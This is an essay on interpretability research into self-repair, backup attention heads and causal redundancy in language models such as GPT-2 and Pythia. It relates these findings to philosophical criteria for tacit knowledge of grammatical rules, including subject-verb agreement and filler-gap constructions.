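The first well-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, built from templates with random names, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

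They measured performance in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Each logit of difference between two tokens multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 2.7. On average the right name scored 3.56 logits higher than the wrong one, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

Wang and colleagues traced this preference to 26 attention heads (28 in the published version of *Interpretability in the Wild*), which do most of the work in three stages:

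1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Other heads extract the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the final word, "to", another group of heads attends to the second "John" and passes the information on, so that the heads in the next stage give less weight to "John".
3. Also at "to", the name mover heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to. Since "John" now has little weight, they mostly copy "Mary" and so raise its score.

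The main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

To check that they had missed nothing, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 per cent. When they searched the ablated model again, they found other heads that now raised the score of "Mary", and they labelled the eight strongest backup heads.

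Only four of these eight behaved much like the name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mainly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines one of the backups, head 10.6. In the intact model, this head already attends to "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the gap, compared with 0.21 after the name movers are removed. So the head was already partly active before the removal, and its contribution to the recovery is small.

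### Measuring the recovery

To measure self-repair, one needs to know how much damage to expect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, based the expectation on a head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's own output adds to the score of the correct next word. It leaves out anything the head achieves by way of later components. If no later component depends on a head with a direct effect of 0.5, ablating it should lower the correct word's score by 0.5. They defined self-repair as the difference between what happens and this expectation:

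self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct word's score, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which has a direct effect near zero, so for this head ΔDE is about −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table shows what other score changes would mean for the same head.

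| Change in the correct word's score | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No recovery |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial recovery |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full recovery |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components do worse as well |

Rushing and Nanda applied the measure to Pythia-1B, ablating its heads one at a time over a million tokens of the text it was trained on. Removing many of the heads, especially those in later layers, harmed the model less than expected from their direct effects. The same was true of other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did a little damage on average.

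Self-repair was also very uneven. Some heads were repaired much more than others, and the same head might be fully repaired on one token and not at all on the next. On some tokens, ablation raised the score of the correct word. The researchers also plotted several heads in a smaller model, Pythia-410M, over 5,000 tokens. For some of these heads, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablation there. An average recovery rate for a model would therefore hide this variation.

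### Backups, released brakes and rescaling

The output can recover because a backup head takes over a job, in which case the model has a second mechanism for it. But the score can also recover without any component taking over, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Head 10.7, which lowered the score of "Mary", illustrates this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what the head does across ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because that word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to "love" in the text and lowers its score, which makes "war" more probable. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this suppression of copying, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

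In the "Mary" task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the copying done by the name movers. When the name movers are ablated, there is less copying to suppress, so the score of "Mary" recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of each head after the name movers to the gap before and after the ablation, and found that these two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the total recovery. The backup heads instead copy the name themselves. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are gone.

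Layer normalisation can also make a model look as though it has repaired itself. Before computing the final scores, the model divides its running list of numbers by a scaling factor, which grows with the size of those numbers. Ablating a head usually makes the list smaller and so reduces the factor, which means that everything left in the list counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derived this formula:

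Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

*S* is the scaling factor before the ablation and *S′* the factor after it. Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original score adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the measured self-repair is 0.19, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They treated this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

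Feed-forward layers, the multilayer perceptrons, can also partly cancel a head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a handful of neurons often accounted for much of a layer's recovery, but that these neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

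McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had seen both kinds of response in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 32 layers. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that a named athlete plays. In one example, ablating layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the middle layers, where recovery was strongest, larger contributions from attention heads and weaker suppression by feed-forward layers together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. By layer 23, almost all of the recovery came from the weaker suppression.

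These forms of recovery have different consequences for Davies's condition. If a second head starts copying "Mary", the model has two states that can do the same job, which raises a problem about causes discussed in the next section. If a brake releases or the remaining scores grow, the original head was the only one doing the job, and the ablation understated its contribution.

### Opposition without any damage

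More of the recovery seems to belong to the second kind than people first thought. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the undamaged model and that ablation only exposes it. It measures how far each ablation pushes a component outside its normal range and how the effects of other components vary with that distance. In the "Mary" circuit, the seven heads that followed the predicted pattern were all counterweights. Counterweights can't explain all of the recovery, though. Head 10.6 was adding slightly to the score of "Mary" before the ablation and added more afterwards, so it looks like a backup.

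*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two responses in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text are removed one by one, the backup response grows and the suppression of copying almost disappears. When the ten heads stay in place but their output no longer reaches certain later heads directly, the suppression of copying also weakens, but the backup heads hardly respond. Whatever triggers the backup heads must therefore reach them indirectly, through some other part of the model.

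Opposition between components is also common in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the running list on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Weakening a layer in such a model should therefore produce some apparent self-repair, because the correction weakens too. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so these corrections can't explain the recovery in the "Mary" circuit.

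### Why training would produce spare parts

Backup heads are puzzling because nobody ablates a model during ordinary use, so they seem to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla 7B showed the Hydra effect despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for backups, though it may have encouraged them in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, without offering evidence, that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that tolerate the damage.

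A simpler explanation for the brakes is that they are useful while the model is intact. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small was somewhat overconfident, and that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 made it underconfident. A head that improves predictions by reducing overconfidence will incidentally soften the effect of ablating whatever it suppresses.

Rushing and Nanda favoured a different explanation for the backups, though they called it speculative. They proposed that each layer refines the model's current prediction of the next word. Several heads can copy names, and the earliest one that finds a name to copy does so. If that head is missing, the name has not yet been copied, so a later head copies it. Two observations support this. The backup heads copied names when given the input that the name movers normally receive, and they already copy names in other kinds of text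 without any ablation.

This second observation matters for tacit knowledge because it means that the backup heads are partial mechanisms whose coverage overlaps with that of the name movers, rather than idle spares. Wang and colleagues similarly remarked that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may well look redundant when researchers test a model on one narrow kind of sentence. For example, two heads that both supply "Mary" here may behave differently on other kinds of sentence.

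Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, don't recover after ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads mattered in four of the models it tested, but reduced GPT-2 large's benefit from repeated text by only 3.6 per cent. The small loss could be due to self-repair, or GPT-2 large may have so many induction heads working at once that losing five would matter little even if none of the others changed.

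Two other papers examine training directly. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measures how well a simple statistical model can predict an attention layer's output from information available before the layer ran. On a scale where 1 means that the output adds nothing new, GPT-2's score rose from 0.52 after 10,000 training steps to 0.72 after 300,000. Ordinary training evidently does little to remove such overlap. A high score doesn't prove that a layer is redundant, though, because a predictable output may still be needed if no other part of the model computes it. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracks the Hydra effect as it emerges in toy models and attributes it to hierarchical structure in the process that generates the training data. If the same holds for large models, the hierarchical structure of language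 may itself encourage redundancy.

Models can also recover from damage to their input, which Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, call "related but distinct" from recovery after ablation. They trained small transformers on intact number sequences and found that the models could often continue a sequence correctly after some of its numbers had been deleted or replaced. A damaged sequence may still contain enough information to determine the next number, so a single mechanism could predict it. The result does show that a model can become robust to damage without being trained on damaged sequences. When Garg and Beck removed up to all eight attention heads from one layer at a time, accuracy stayed close to normal on average. This suggests that no single layer was essential, but it doesn't show whether other layers compensated for the removal or were already doing the same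 work.

### Redundancy in grammatical tasks

Most of this evidence is not about grammar. The Hydra experiments tested recall of facts, and Rushing and Nanda measured predictions on text of all kinds. Even the "Mary" circuit, which has a grammatical label, relies on finding the name that occurs only once. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent, even though Mary was still the indirect object.

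The clearest hint of redundancy in grammar comes from attention heads that attend from a verb to its subject. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether these heads determine agreement by forcing them to attend to another noun, such as "cabinet" instead of "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The model's predictions still fit the subject better than the other noun. One explanation is that the subject's number also reaches the verb by another route. But the paper raises the possibility that the attention pattern is a by-product of whatever mechanism produces agreement, in which case the heads never determined agreement and the result is not evidence of redundancy.

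Other studies have found what looks like a single mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, the same model in which Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair. Ten neurons at the subject feed one attention head, 13.7, which carries the subject's number to the point where the model predicts the verb. There, eight more neurons promote or suppress particular verb forms. Head 13.7 is a very strong candidate for a causal common factor. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) reports that several heads are involved in every sentence type tested, and that performance falls drastically without them. But two of these heads are in layer 0, and damage that early in a model may impair much more than verbs.

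These findings don't rule out backups. In the "Mary" study, a simplified circuit without the backup heads reproduced the model's normal behaviour about as well as the full circuit did. A circuit can therefore account for what an intact model does and still omit heads that would take over if others were disabled. Rushing and Nanda's measure wouldn't necessarily reveal backups either. Head 13.7 passes the subject's number to later neurons, so much of its influence is indirect. If a head had no direct effect at all and a backup replaced it perfectly, both terms of the measure would be zero, as they would for a head that had never mattered. Rushing and Nanda acknowledged that counting only direct effects was a serious limitation.

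Damage to grammar isn't always fully repaired. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disrupts a special class of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, in groups of four layers, and tests the model on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts. Disrupting the early layers caused the most errors, especially in subject-verb agreement and in ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader supplies. As it disrupted more layers, errors rose steadily, including errors with filler-gap dependencies. So later layers didn't fully make up for the loss. They may have made up for part of it, but the experiment can't show this because it doesn't estimate how much damage to expect without repair.

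A direct test would repeat the second half of the "Mary" experiment on agreement. Researchers would ablate head 13.7 and then search the model again for other heads that carry the subject's number to the verb. They would need to test different kinds of sentence separately, since a head that takes over when a short phrase separates subject and verb might do nothing when a long clause separates them.

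## Overdetermination and preemption as problems for the criterion

A model with a backup head has two states that can do the same job, whereas Evans's criterion requires a single state that helps to cause every response. Whether these conflict depends on when a state counts as a cause. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of redundant causation. In overdetermination, two or more causes are active at once, and each would have been enough on its own. In preemption, one cause produces the event, and a backup would have produced it if the first had not.

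### Two heads and one verb

Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and is about to predict the verb. Two attention heads, A and B, can each copy the subject's number from "keys" to the position before the verb. Let the output be the lead of "are" over "is" in logits, and suppose that the lead is 1 in the intact model. The heads could produce it in three ways:

- **Additive contribution:** each head adds 0.5 to the lead.
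- **Overdetermination:** each head delivers enough for a lead of 1, and a later neuron responds no more strongly to two deliveries than to one.
- **Preemption:** A delivers enough for a lead of 1 and in doing so keeps B quiet. If A fails, B delivers the same amount.

| Arrangement | Lead in the intact model | Without A | Without B | Without both | What B delivers in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
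| Additive contribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Half of the lead |
| Overdetermination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Enough for the whole lead |
| Preemption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. When the two heads' contributions add up, both heads pass, because ablating either one halves the lead of "are". A researcher who records only which verb ranks higher would miss both effects, since "are" stays ahead. Under overdetermination and preemption, neither head passes, although between them they produce the whole lead. Ablation also can't distinguish these two arrangements, so a researcher has to look at what B does while A is still working.

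### Holding other factors fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in 2001. They describe a situation by a set of variables, with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of the others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If we hold some other variables at suitable values, the outcome would not have happened without the event.
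3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit match may cause a fire, but dropping the match and sneezing doesn't count as a further cause.

Versions of the definition differ over which values the other variables may take. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) allows only their actual values. In his main example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because no actual fact we could hold fixed would make the outcome depend on it.

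By the same reasoning, head A is the cause under preemption. B delivers nothing in the intact model, so if researchers ablate A and freeze B's output at its intact value, the lead falls to 0.

This method doesn't work for overdetermination, because B was active in the intact model, and holding it there preserves the lead when A is removed. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition let us suppose, with some restrictions, that B is switched off, so they count each head as a cause. Halpern's 2015 version counts the pair as the cause and each head as part of it. He gives the same verdict on a forest fire when lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it. But if we add variables that distinguish a fire started by lightning alone, by the match alone, and by both, his version counts the lightning and the match each as a cause in its own right. Halpern thinks this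 is right, because someone who includes those variables cares how the fire started.

The definition remains disputed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argued that the two main theories in this tradition violate a constraint that any theory of causes should respect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a later approach by Beckers, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. That would make each overdetermining head a cause, since each is sufficient by itself. Davies's condition doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it requires a state that figures in the causal explanation of each response, and a part of a cause does figure in that explanation.

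### Causes that researchers miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argued that these problems also arise in interpretability, because most of its causal methods compare a model's output with and without an intervention. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will tend to miss components that do overlapping work. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, this method will more often miss the components that encode those kinds. Agreement may be one of them, since a 2022 study by Tucker and colleagues, which Mueller cites, found redundancy in how networks handle it.

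Mueller classed backup heads as a case of preemption, and held that simple ablation would reveal the active head but not its backup. This is right if the backup restores only part of the output, as is usual. If the backup restores all of it, as in the table, ablation fails to reveal the active head too.

Interchange interventions have a related weakness. *Position* (2026), a critique of causal claims in interpretability, points out that researchers who insert activations assume, often without saying so, that they are not activating a dormant parallel circuit. Mueller recommended varying the data and the interventions, for example by switching components on where they are normally inactive as well as switching them off.

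Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar recommendation in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They treated the connections into a component as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes a share. To tell the gates apart, they used two interventions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces an activation with its value on an altered sentence. Denoising starts from the altered run and restores the normal activation. Noising one input of an OR gate changes little, because the other still works, but denoising one input is enough to restore the answer. AND gates show the opposite pattern, and ADDER gates respond to both interventions.

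The gates mostly behaved as predicted on GPT-2 small's "Mary" task. Removing one input of an OR gate had little effect, and removing two inputs of an ADDER gate did significantly more damage than removing one. But the sorting depends on both searches selecting about the same number of connections. Both searches would also miss a backup that is completely idle in the normal run, because restoring its normal activation would restore nothing. To find it, researchers have to ablate the working head first, as Wang and colleagues did.

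Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects in neural networks often add up. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how easily additive effects can be mistaken for alternatives. Small models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and set them to the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. This usually changed the model's answer from the final term to the middle one, in this example from "Paris" to "France".

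Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. But the neurons' effects were close to additive, and such pairs turned up mainly where the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. This pattern is tentative, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. It may arise because a small effect is enough to change the answer when the lead is small, and more than one set of neurons can produce it.

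Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, made a stronger claim about GPT-2, that several mechanisms for the "Mary" task coexist in the normal model. They searched for subnetworks that could do the task with the rest of the model switched off, and penalised each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the subnetworks always preferred the right name, although they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either. The paper contrasts this with backup heads, which respond to damage.

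Their own figures make it hard to treat the two subnetworks as overdetermining causes. When they removed one subnetwork from the model, more than 90 per cent of the other remained, but accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two names. As the table shows, an overdetermined output should survive the loss of one cause. Either the few connections the two share are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with the surviving subnetwork. In both cases, a subnetwork's performance in isolation is weak evidence about what causes the answer in the whole model.

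### When two heads are a problem

Suppose that A and B each deliver the subject's number in every sentence that the agreement rule covers. Then each is part of the explanation of every response. Davies's condition requires a common factor but allows more than one, so the model satisfies it through either one. This kind of overdetermination undermines the evidence from loss, but the criterion is still satisfied. The same is true of additive heads that both contribute in every sentence, and of preemption when A always delivers the number.

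The criterion faces a problem when the heads divide the cases between them, for example into near and distant subjects. A less obvious division can arise even when each head could handle every case. If the head that finds the subject first suppresses the other, A may be first in some sentences and B in others, so neither causes every response.

### "A or B" as the common factor

Someone might reply that the common factor is the state in which A or B is operating. The model is in this state for every sentence the rule covers, and it loses the verb's number when it is not.

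But the listiform speaker then qualifies too, because each sentence containing *a* involves one of ten states. A disjunction of all hundred states would also satisfy the criterion for the predication axiom. So the listiform speaker would tacitly know the twenty-one-axiom theory, the twenty-axiom theory and the list itself, and we could no longer use the criterion to choose between them.

We therefore need a restriction on disjunctions. Schröder's amendment faced a similar problem with look-up tables, which were excluded by counting something as one structure only if its parts can't be separated. But that limit would also exclude two redundant heads, since researchers can ablate one and leave the other working. A better restriction is to count "A or B" as one state only if A and B could each produce the right response in all the cases the rule covers. Two heads that can both handle every sentence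 pass, even if only one is active at a time. The listiform speaker's states fail, because the state for "Fa" doesn't help with "Fb". A pair in which one head handles near subjects and the other distant ones also rightly fails, since together they amount to a list with two entries.

The restriction corresponds to something researchers can find in a model. When Chen, Yang and colleagues compared their gates with the known "Mary" circuit, the OR gates almost always joined inputs with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined inputs with different functions. This suggests that OR gates link interchangeable parts, though parts that share a function on one task may not be interchangeable on every kind of sentence.

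Suppose researchers retrain the model on a dialect in which plural subjects take "is". If head B is inactive throughout, it may keep the old rule, which would reappear as soon as somebody ablated head A. The two heads would then hold separate copies of the rule, and changing one would not change the other. It seems enough for the model to know the rule now that each head covers all the cases, but the model has a single grasp of the rule, which it would revise as a whole, only if the heads also change together.

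### A common factor upstream

A and B may also have a common cause earlier in the model. Both heads might read the subject's number from the same neurons at "keys", like the ten that feed the agreement head in Pythia-1B. The activation of those neurons would be a single state in the ordinary sense, with no need for disjunctions. An interchange intervention on them would change the output of both heads.

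However, a shared cause may have nothing to do with the rule, as with the nutrient supply in Davies's grid of memory cells. Yavuz found a similar dependence in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Switching off twelve neurons reduced the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, and the effect carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supported every answer but showed no sign of carrying information specific to any one of them.

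The neurons at "keys" carry relevant information, but they may correspond to the axiom that "keys" is plural rather than to the agreement rule. That axiom also matters for choosing "these" over "this" and "they" over "it". The agreement rule connects the noun's number to the form of the verb, and in the example the two heads make that connection. A shared source would be a causal common factor for the axiom, but the rule would still have two mechanisms.

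A common factor *after* the heads would be more promising. If both heads pass the subject's number to the same neurons, and these favour "are" whichever head has supplied it, then the neurons operate in every case and are part of the connection between subject and verb. The overdetermined model in the table has such a neuron, because something has to keep the effect from doubling when both heads supply the number.

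Researchers also have to test whether a proposed source affects the verb itself, because tracing the links one at a time doesn't establish that the source helps to cause the response. In one of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a source may affect head A, and head A may affect the verb, without the source making any difference to the verb.

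### One state at a higher level of description

Davies's own work suggests a different reply. In discussing connectionism, he separated modularity of processing from modularity of the network and modularity of the tissue. Roughly, a system's processing is modular if separate steps correspond to separate parts of the theory, but the units of a network or the regions of a brain needn't divide in the same way. For example, if a computer writes every file to two disks, the user has one letter and edits it once, although the hardware holds two copies. Similarly, heads A and B could be two pieces of network that carry out the single processing step of bringing the subject's number to the verb.

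This reply fits the criterion better than the others, because Evans and Davies never required a state to occupy a single component. It also eases Wright's worry about when two neural states count as one, since the answer would depend on processing instead of anatomy. But almost anything forms a single state if we describe it abstractly enough. Described that way, even the listiform speaker has a single ability to understand a hundred sentences. So the reply needs the same restriction as "A or B". Two heads form one processing step if each contributes in every case or could carry out the whole step in every case. Otherwise the higher-level description gives one name to several mechanisms.

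Coarse descriptions can also make a mechanism look more complete than it is. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits from Pythia models by keeping either only the connections their search had selected or every outgoing connection of the components involved. The second, coarser method raised the accuracy of one incomplete circuit by 85 percentage points, so much of its apparent success came from connections outside the circuit.

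### The same cases or different cases

Researchers can find out whether mechanisms are redundant or handle different cases by identifying the components that matter for one kind of input and testing them on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of random words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control sample, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common words differed, which might suggest that the models had separate mechanisms for them.

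However, connections that the search selected for only one band also helped with the others. In the smallest model, they improved accuracy on other bands 81 per cent as much as on their own, and in the largest, 97 per cent as much. Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches. The search seems to have been choosing among largely interchangeable connections, so the differences between circuits weren't evidence of a division of labour.

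A negative result like this would mean little if the test couldn't detect a real division. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the method detected the difference.

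They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb. In all five models, the circuits again differed between bands but worked across them, and the connections that most bands shared were enough to achieve nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. So these models probably don't have one mechanism for agreement with rare nouns and another for agreement with common ones. But frequency isn't a grammatical distinction, and all the prompts had the same six-token format, so the experiment couldn't have detected separate mechanisms for near and distant subjects, or for different grammatical constructions.

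## One mechanism or several for displaced phrases

Displaced phrases are a good test of whether a language model has separate mechanisms for different grammatical constructions, because linguists have long argued about whether one rule covers them all. Questions such as "What did the lion eat __?" and relative clauses such as "the goat that the lion ate __" both link a displaced phrase, called the filler, to a gap. Two other English constructions do the same:

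- a cleft, which singles something out: "It was the goat that the lion ate __."
- topicalisation, which puts the topic first: "That goat, the lion ate __."

In all four constructions, the filler and the gap must occur together. "It was the goat that the lion ate the zebra" is ill formed because it has a filler but no gap, and "It was clear that the lion devoured" because it has a gap but no filler.

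### The case for a single rule

A filler can be a long way from its gap, as in "What did the keeper say that the visitor thought the lion ate __?" But some phrases block the link, and in 1967 the linguist John Ross named them islands. The subject of a clause is one. "Which lion did the keeper photograph a cub of __?" is fine, but "Which lion did a cub of __ bite the keeper?" is not. Ross found that islands block the other constructions too, so the relative clause in "the lion that a cub of __ bit the keeper" and the fronted phrase in "That lion, a cub of __ bit the keeper" are also bad. A grammar with one rule for the link has to state each exception only once, instead of repeating it in a separate rule for each construction.

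A single rule would also make learning easier. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* that a learner with a shared representation could generalise from a few constructions to the rest, while a learner who acquired each construction separately would need enough examples of every one, including rare ones such as topicalisation.

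Linguists who take a usage-based approach see a grammar as a set of constructions, each pairing a form with a function. In 2020, Abeillé and colleagues used this approach to argue that subjects block questions because a question focuses on its filler, while a subject usually contains background information. On this account, subjects shouldn't block relative clauses or topicalisation, which don't focus on their fillers. In *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025), Cartner, Kogan and colleagues asked people to rate sentences of all three kinds. They found a penalty for gaps inside subjects that was about the same size in each construction, even though people rated some constructions lower overall. This is good evidence against Abeillé's account, but it doesn't refute it. The difference Abeillé found in English between questions and relative clauses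 appears only when a preposition moves along with the filler ("of which lion"), and Cartner and colleagues tested sentences that leave the preposition behind.

As with Quine's two grammars, ratings also can't show how many rules a speaker has, so we have to look at the internal causes.

### Moving one feature between sentences

Researchers have looked for these causes in language models with distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed. An ordinary interchange intervention replaces a whole activation with the one from another sentence. Distributed alignment search replaces only one feature of it. The method starts from pairs of sentences such as these:

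- The source sentence, "I know who the man liked", should continue with a full stop, because it has a filler and therefore a gap.
- The base sentence, "I know that the man liked", should continue with an object, such as "him".

Let *s* and *b* be the model's activations at the same place in the two sentences, for example after a given layer at the word "liked". The method learns a direction *a*, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations, scaled to have length 1. It then replaces *b* with:

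b + (s·a − b·a)a

The product s·a, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, measures how far *s* lies along the direction. Suppose that activations had only two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, and that *a* is (0.6, 0.8), *b* is (2, 1) and *s* is (3, 4). The calculation has three steps:

1. The base lies at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along the direction, and the source at 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.
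2. The difference is 3, and 3 times *a* is (1.8, 2.4).
3. Adding this to *b* gives (3.8, 3.4), which lies at 5 along the direction, as the source does, and otherwise matches the base.

The remaining layers then run on the altered activation. If the direction encodes the presence of a filler, the model should now predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked".

Researchers find the direction *a* by keeping the model's parameters fixed and adjusting *a* until the intervention produces the source sentence's next word in many such pairs. They measure success by the change in log-odds. Suppose "him" is four times as probable as the full stop before the intervention and a quarter as probable afterwards. The odds have shifted by a factor of 16, so the score is the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.8. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect.

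### Transfer between seven constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, applied the method to three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They built sentences for seven constructions, shown here with the expected next word in bold. The last column gives how many examples of each they found in 16,622 sentences of web text.

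| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** | 308, including those after "wonder" |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** | Counted above |
| Main question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** | 82 |
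| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** | 6 |

They learned directions at every layer and each word from the filler to the verb. In the main experiment, they left one construction out of the training and tested whether the direction learned from the others worked on it.

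The first of two controls was subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The boy that the man liked" or "The boys that the man liked". The distance between the relevant words is similar, but the choice doesn't depend on a gap. The second control contrasted "Yesterday some man ran", which continues with a full stop, with "Yesterday some man liked", which continues with "him". The embedded questions and their counterparts have the same two continuations, but neither control sentence has a filler. A direction that only encoded "end the sentence here" would work on this control too.

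In single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every position. If the model had a completely separate mechanism for each construction, we would have no reason to expect this.

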